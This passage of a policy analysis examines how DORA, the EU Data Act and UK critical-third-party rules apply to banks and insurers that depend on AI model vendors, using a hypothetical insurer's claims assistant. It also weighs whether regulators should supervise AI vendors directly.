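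Under Article 29, the firm must consider before signing whether the vendor would be hard to replace, and whether it already depends on the same vendor, or a closely connected one, for other important functions. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and consider what would happen to its data if the vendor went bankrupt. The article does not forbid relying on a single vendor, so the invented insurer could stay with one if it had assessed the risk properly and could defend the decision.

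Article 30 requires every technology contract to specify where the vendor processes data, how the customer gets its data back if the vendor fails, and what help the vendor gives after an incident. Contracts for critical or important functions must also include rights of inspection and audit, and a transition period during which the vendor keeps the service running while the customer moves.

Anthropic's published terms provide for 30 days' notice and no transition period, so they do not meet that last requirement by themselves. An insurer that uses the model for claims therefore needs an addendum. DORA gives the insurer some bargaining power, because a vendor that refuses such terms cannot properly serve any EU bank or insurer in a critical function. But Article 30 binds the insurer, not the vendor, so if the vendor refuses, the insurer has to find another one or keep the model out of claims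 handling.

DORA also sets reporting deadlines that a financial firm could struggle to meet if its vendor is slow to notify it. The firm must report a major incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A vendor's promise to give notice "without undue delay" is too vague for an insurer that then has to work out which claims a thief has read.

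European regulators can supervise some technology providers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that they used firms' registers to identify providers that many firms depend on. They designated 19 as critical on 18 November 2025, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that these include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. The first list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

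The supervisors may examine a designated company's risk management, incident reporting, subcontracting and security, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). An insurer that buys Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud is therefore buying it through a supervised company. Supervisors can ask Amazon how it manages its subcontractors, but they cannot examine Anthropic's training or release decisions in the same way.

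### How far the EU Data Act reaches

The EU Data Act gives customers in every sector the right to switch between cloud services, which it calls data processing services. Since September 2025, a vendor may require at most two months' notice of a switch. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the transition, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, vendors may no longer charge for switching.

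The Act defines a data processing service as on-demand access over a network to shared, scalable computing resources. It does not mention AI models by name, but a hosted model fits the definition fairly well, since thousands of customers use the same machines whenever they need them. A vendor could argue that it sells answers, not computing resources. No court seems to have ruled on this.

Even if the Act applies, it probably does not cover the adapter. Customers can export data they put into a service or generated by using it, but not the vendor's trade secrets or intellectual property. They can also take digital assets they have a right to use independently of the contract. The hypothetical insurer can use its adapter only under the contract, and the vendor could argue that the file reveals secrets of its base model. Even if the insurer could download the adapter, it would not work elsewhere.

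The Act would therefore mostly help the insurer recover its policy wordings, fraud manual and training examples, which it already has copies of. The Act is more useful to a company that kept its only copy of such material with the vendor. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several of the Act's duties.

### The UK's rules and the AI Consortium

British regulators require banks and insurers to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to that service. Firms must show that they can stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby argues that a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime is poorly suited to AI, because a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse.

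Shelby also proposes setting a tolerance for correctness. The hypothetical insurer could treat its assistant as failed if the assistant decides fewer than 704 of the 800 test claims correctly, the pass mark in the insurer's switching exercise. Shelby also sorts AI systems by how critical they are and how easily a firm could manage without them. The claims assistant is critical, but handlers can still draft letters themselves. If the insurer dismissed half the handlers, or they lost the skill, it could no longer rely on that backup. Shelby's examples are illustrations and the method has not yet been trialled, but the point about staff is convincing.

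The UK Treasury can also designate providers as critical third parties, which the Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise directly. The rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a company only after designation, so they applied to no company for the first 18 months (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The first four, supervised from 13 July 2026, are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies, but none of the four is a specialist AI developer (FIN, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026).

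The Bank of England also runs an AI Consortium, a discussion group with members from industry. Raconteur reports that, according to the group's minutes, concentration stems from "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. If that is right, customers cannot solve the problem just by shopping around. The minutes record the views of informed people and do not measure how concentrated the market is.

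### Warnings and measurements

Central banks and international bodies have mostly issued warnings. In May 2024, researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that over-reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system's operations more fragile, according to Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services*. The IMF listed reliance on a few AI providers among the risks to financial markets in October 2024. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called reliance on a few model and computing providers a potential source of systemic risk, according to Shelby. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, warned in July 2026 about the effect of AI advances on the security of banks' technology, which is a related danger but not the same as sharing a vendor.

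There is little data on how much firms depend on AI vendors. The Bank of England and Cambridge surveys described earlier show that many firms use the same vendors, but not how many would have to stop work if a vendor failed. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data.

The warnings are plausible, since outages at shared cloud providers have already stopped many companies at once. But no central bank appears to have published an estimate of what a long failure of one AI vendor would cost the financial system. DORA's registers could supply part of the data for such an estimate, because they show which firms use which provider for which function.

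### Whether regulators should act on vendors directly

One argument for supervising AI vendors directly is that a regulator can see risks that a single customer cannot. Suppose ten insurers each use OpenAI for claims and keep Anthropic as a fallback. Each plan is sensible and satisfies Article 29, but if OpenAI failed, all ten insurers would need spare capacity from Anthropic on the same day. A regulator that compared the plans would see this and could ask Anthropic whether it had enough capacity, a question no single insurer could press very hard.

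A regulator can also demand things that a customer paying €25,000 a year will never get, such as joint tests and detailed incident reports. Customers tend to spend too little on resilience because much of the benefit goes to others, as Asensio and colleagues found in their model of cloud outages.

Direct supervision also has drawbacks. The EU has about 30 supervisors for its 19 designated companies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is a small team for companies of this size, even before the EU adds AI developers to the list. Designation is also slow, and HM Treasury (2024) expects each case to take around six months from the regulators' recommendation. The order of the leading AI vendors can change within a year, so the list could be out of date soon after publication.

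CeFPro Connect's *EU names critical tech providers as DORA oversight tightens* (2025) notes that if a provider ignores the EU's supervisors, regulators can publicise the failure or make banks and insurers suspend its services. Suspension is the strongest sanction, but it is hard to use because it would cause the interruption that the rules exist to prevent. A vendor might reasonably doubt that regulators would ever order it. Firms might also treat a provider's designation as critical as official approval and prepare less, although PayTechLaw stresses that firms' own duties do not change.

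Neither a European supervisor nor a contract can override an American government order. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both allow suspension when the law requires it, and customers had no contractual notice period to rely on during the June suspension. Supervision would help more with outages, weak security and late breach notices, which a vendor can control.

Most of these protections apply only in finance. A hospital or software company using the same vendor has its contract, data protection law and perhaps the Data Act, but no regulator checks its exit plan. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against theft, but not to keep any customer's service running.

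There is a good case for supervising the largest AI vendors directly where many financial firms use the same one for critical work, but regulators do not yet know how often that happens. They could start by adding up the entries in the registers and publishing, without naming firms, how many critical functions depend on each vendor and how many have it as their fallback. This would cost little, and the invented insurer could use the figures to choose a fallback that its competitors would not all need on the same day.
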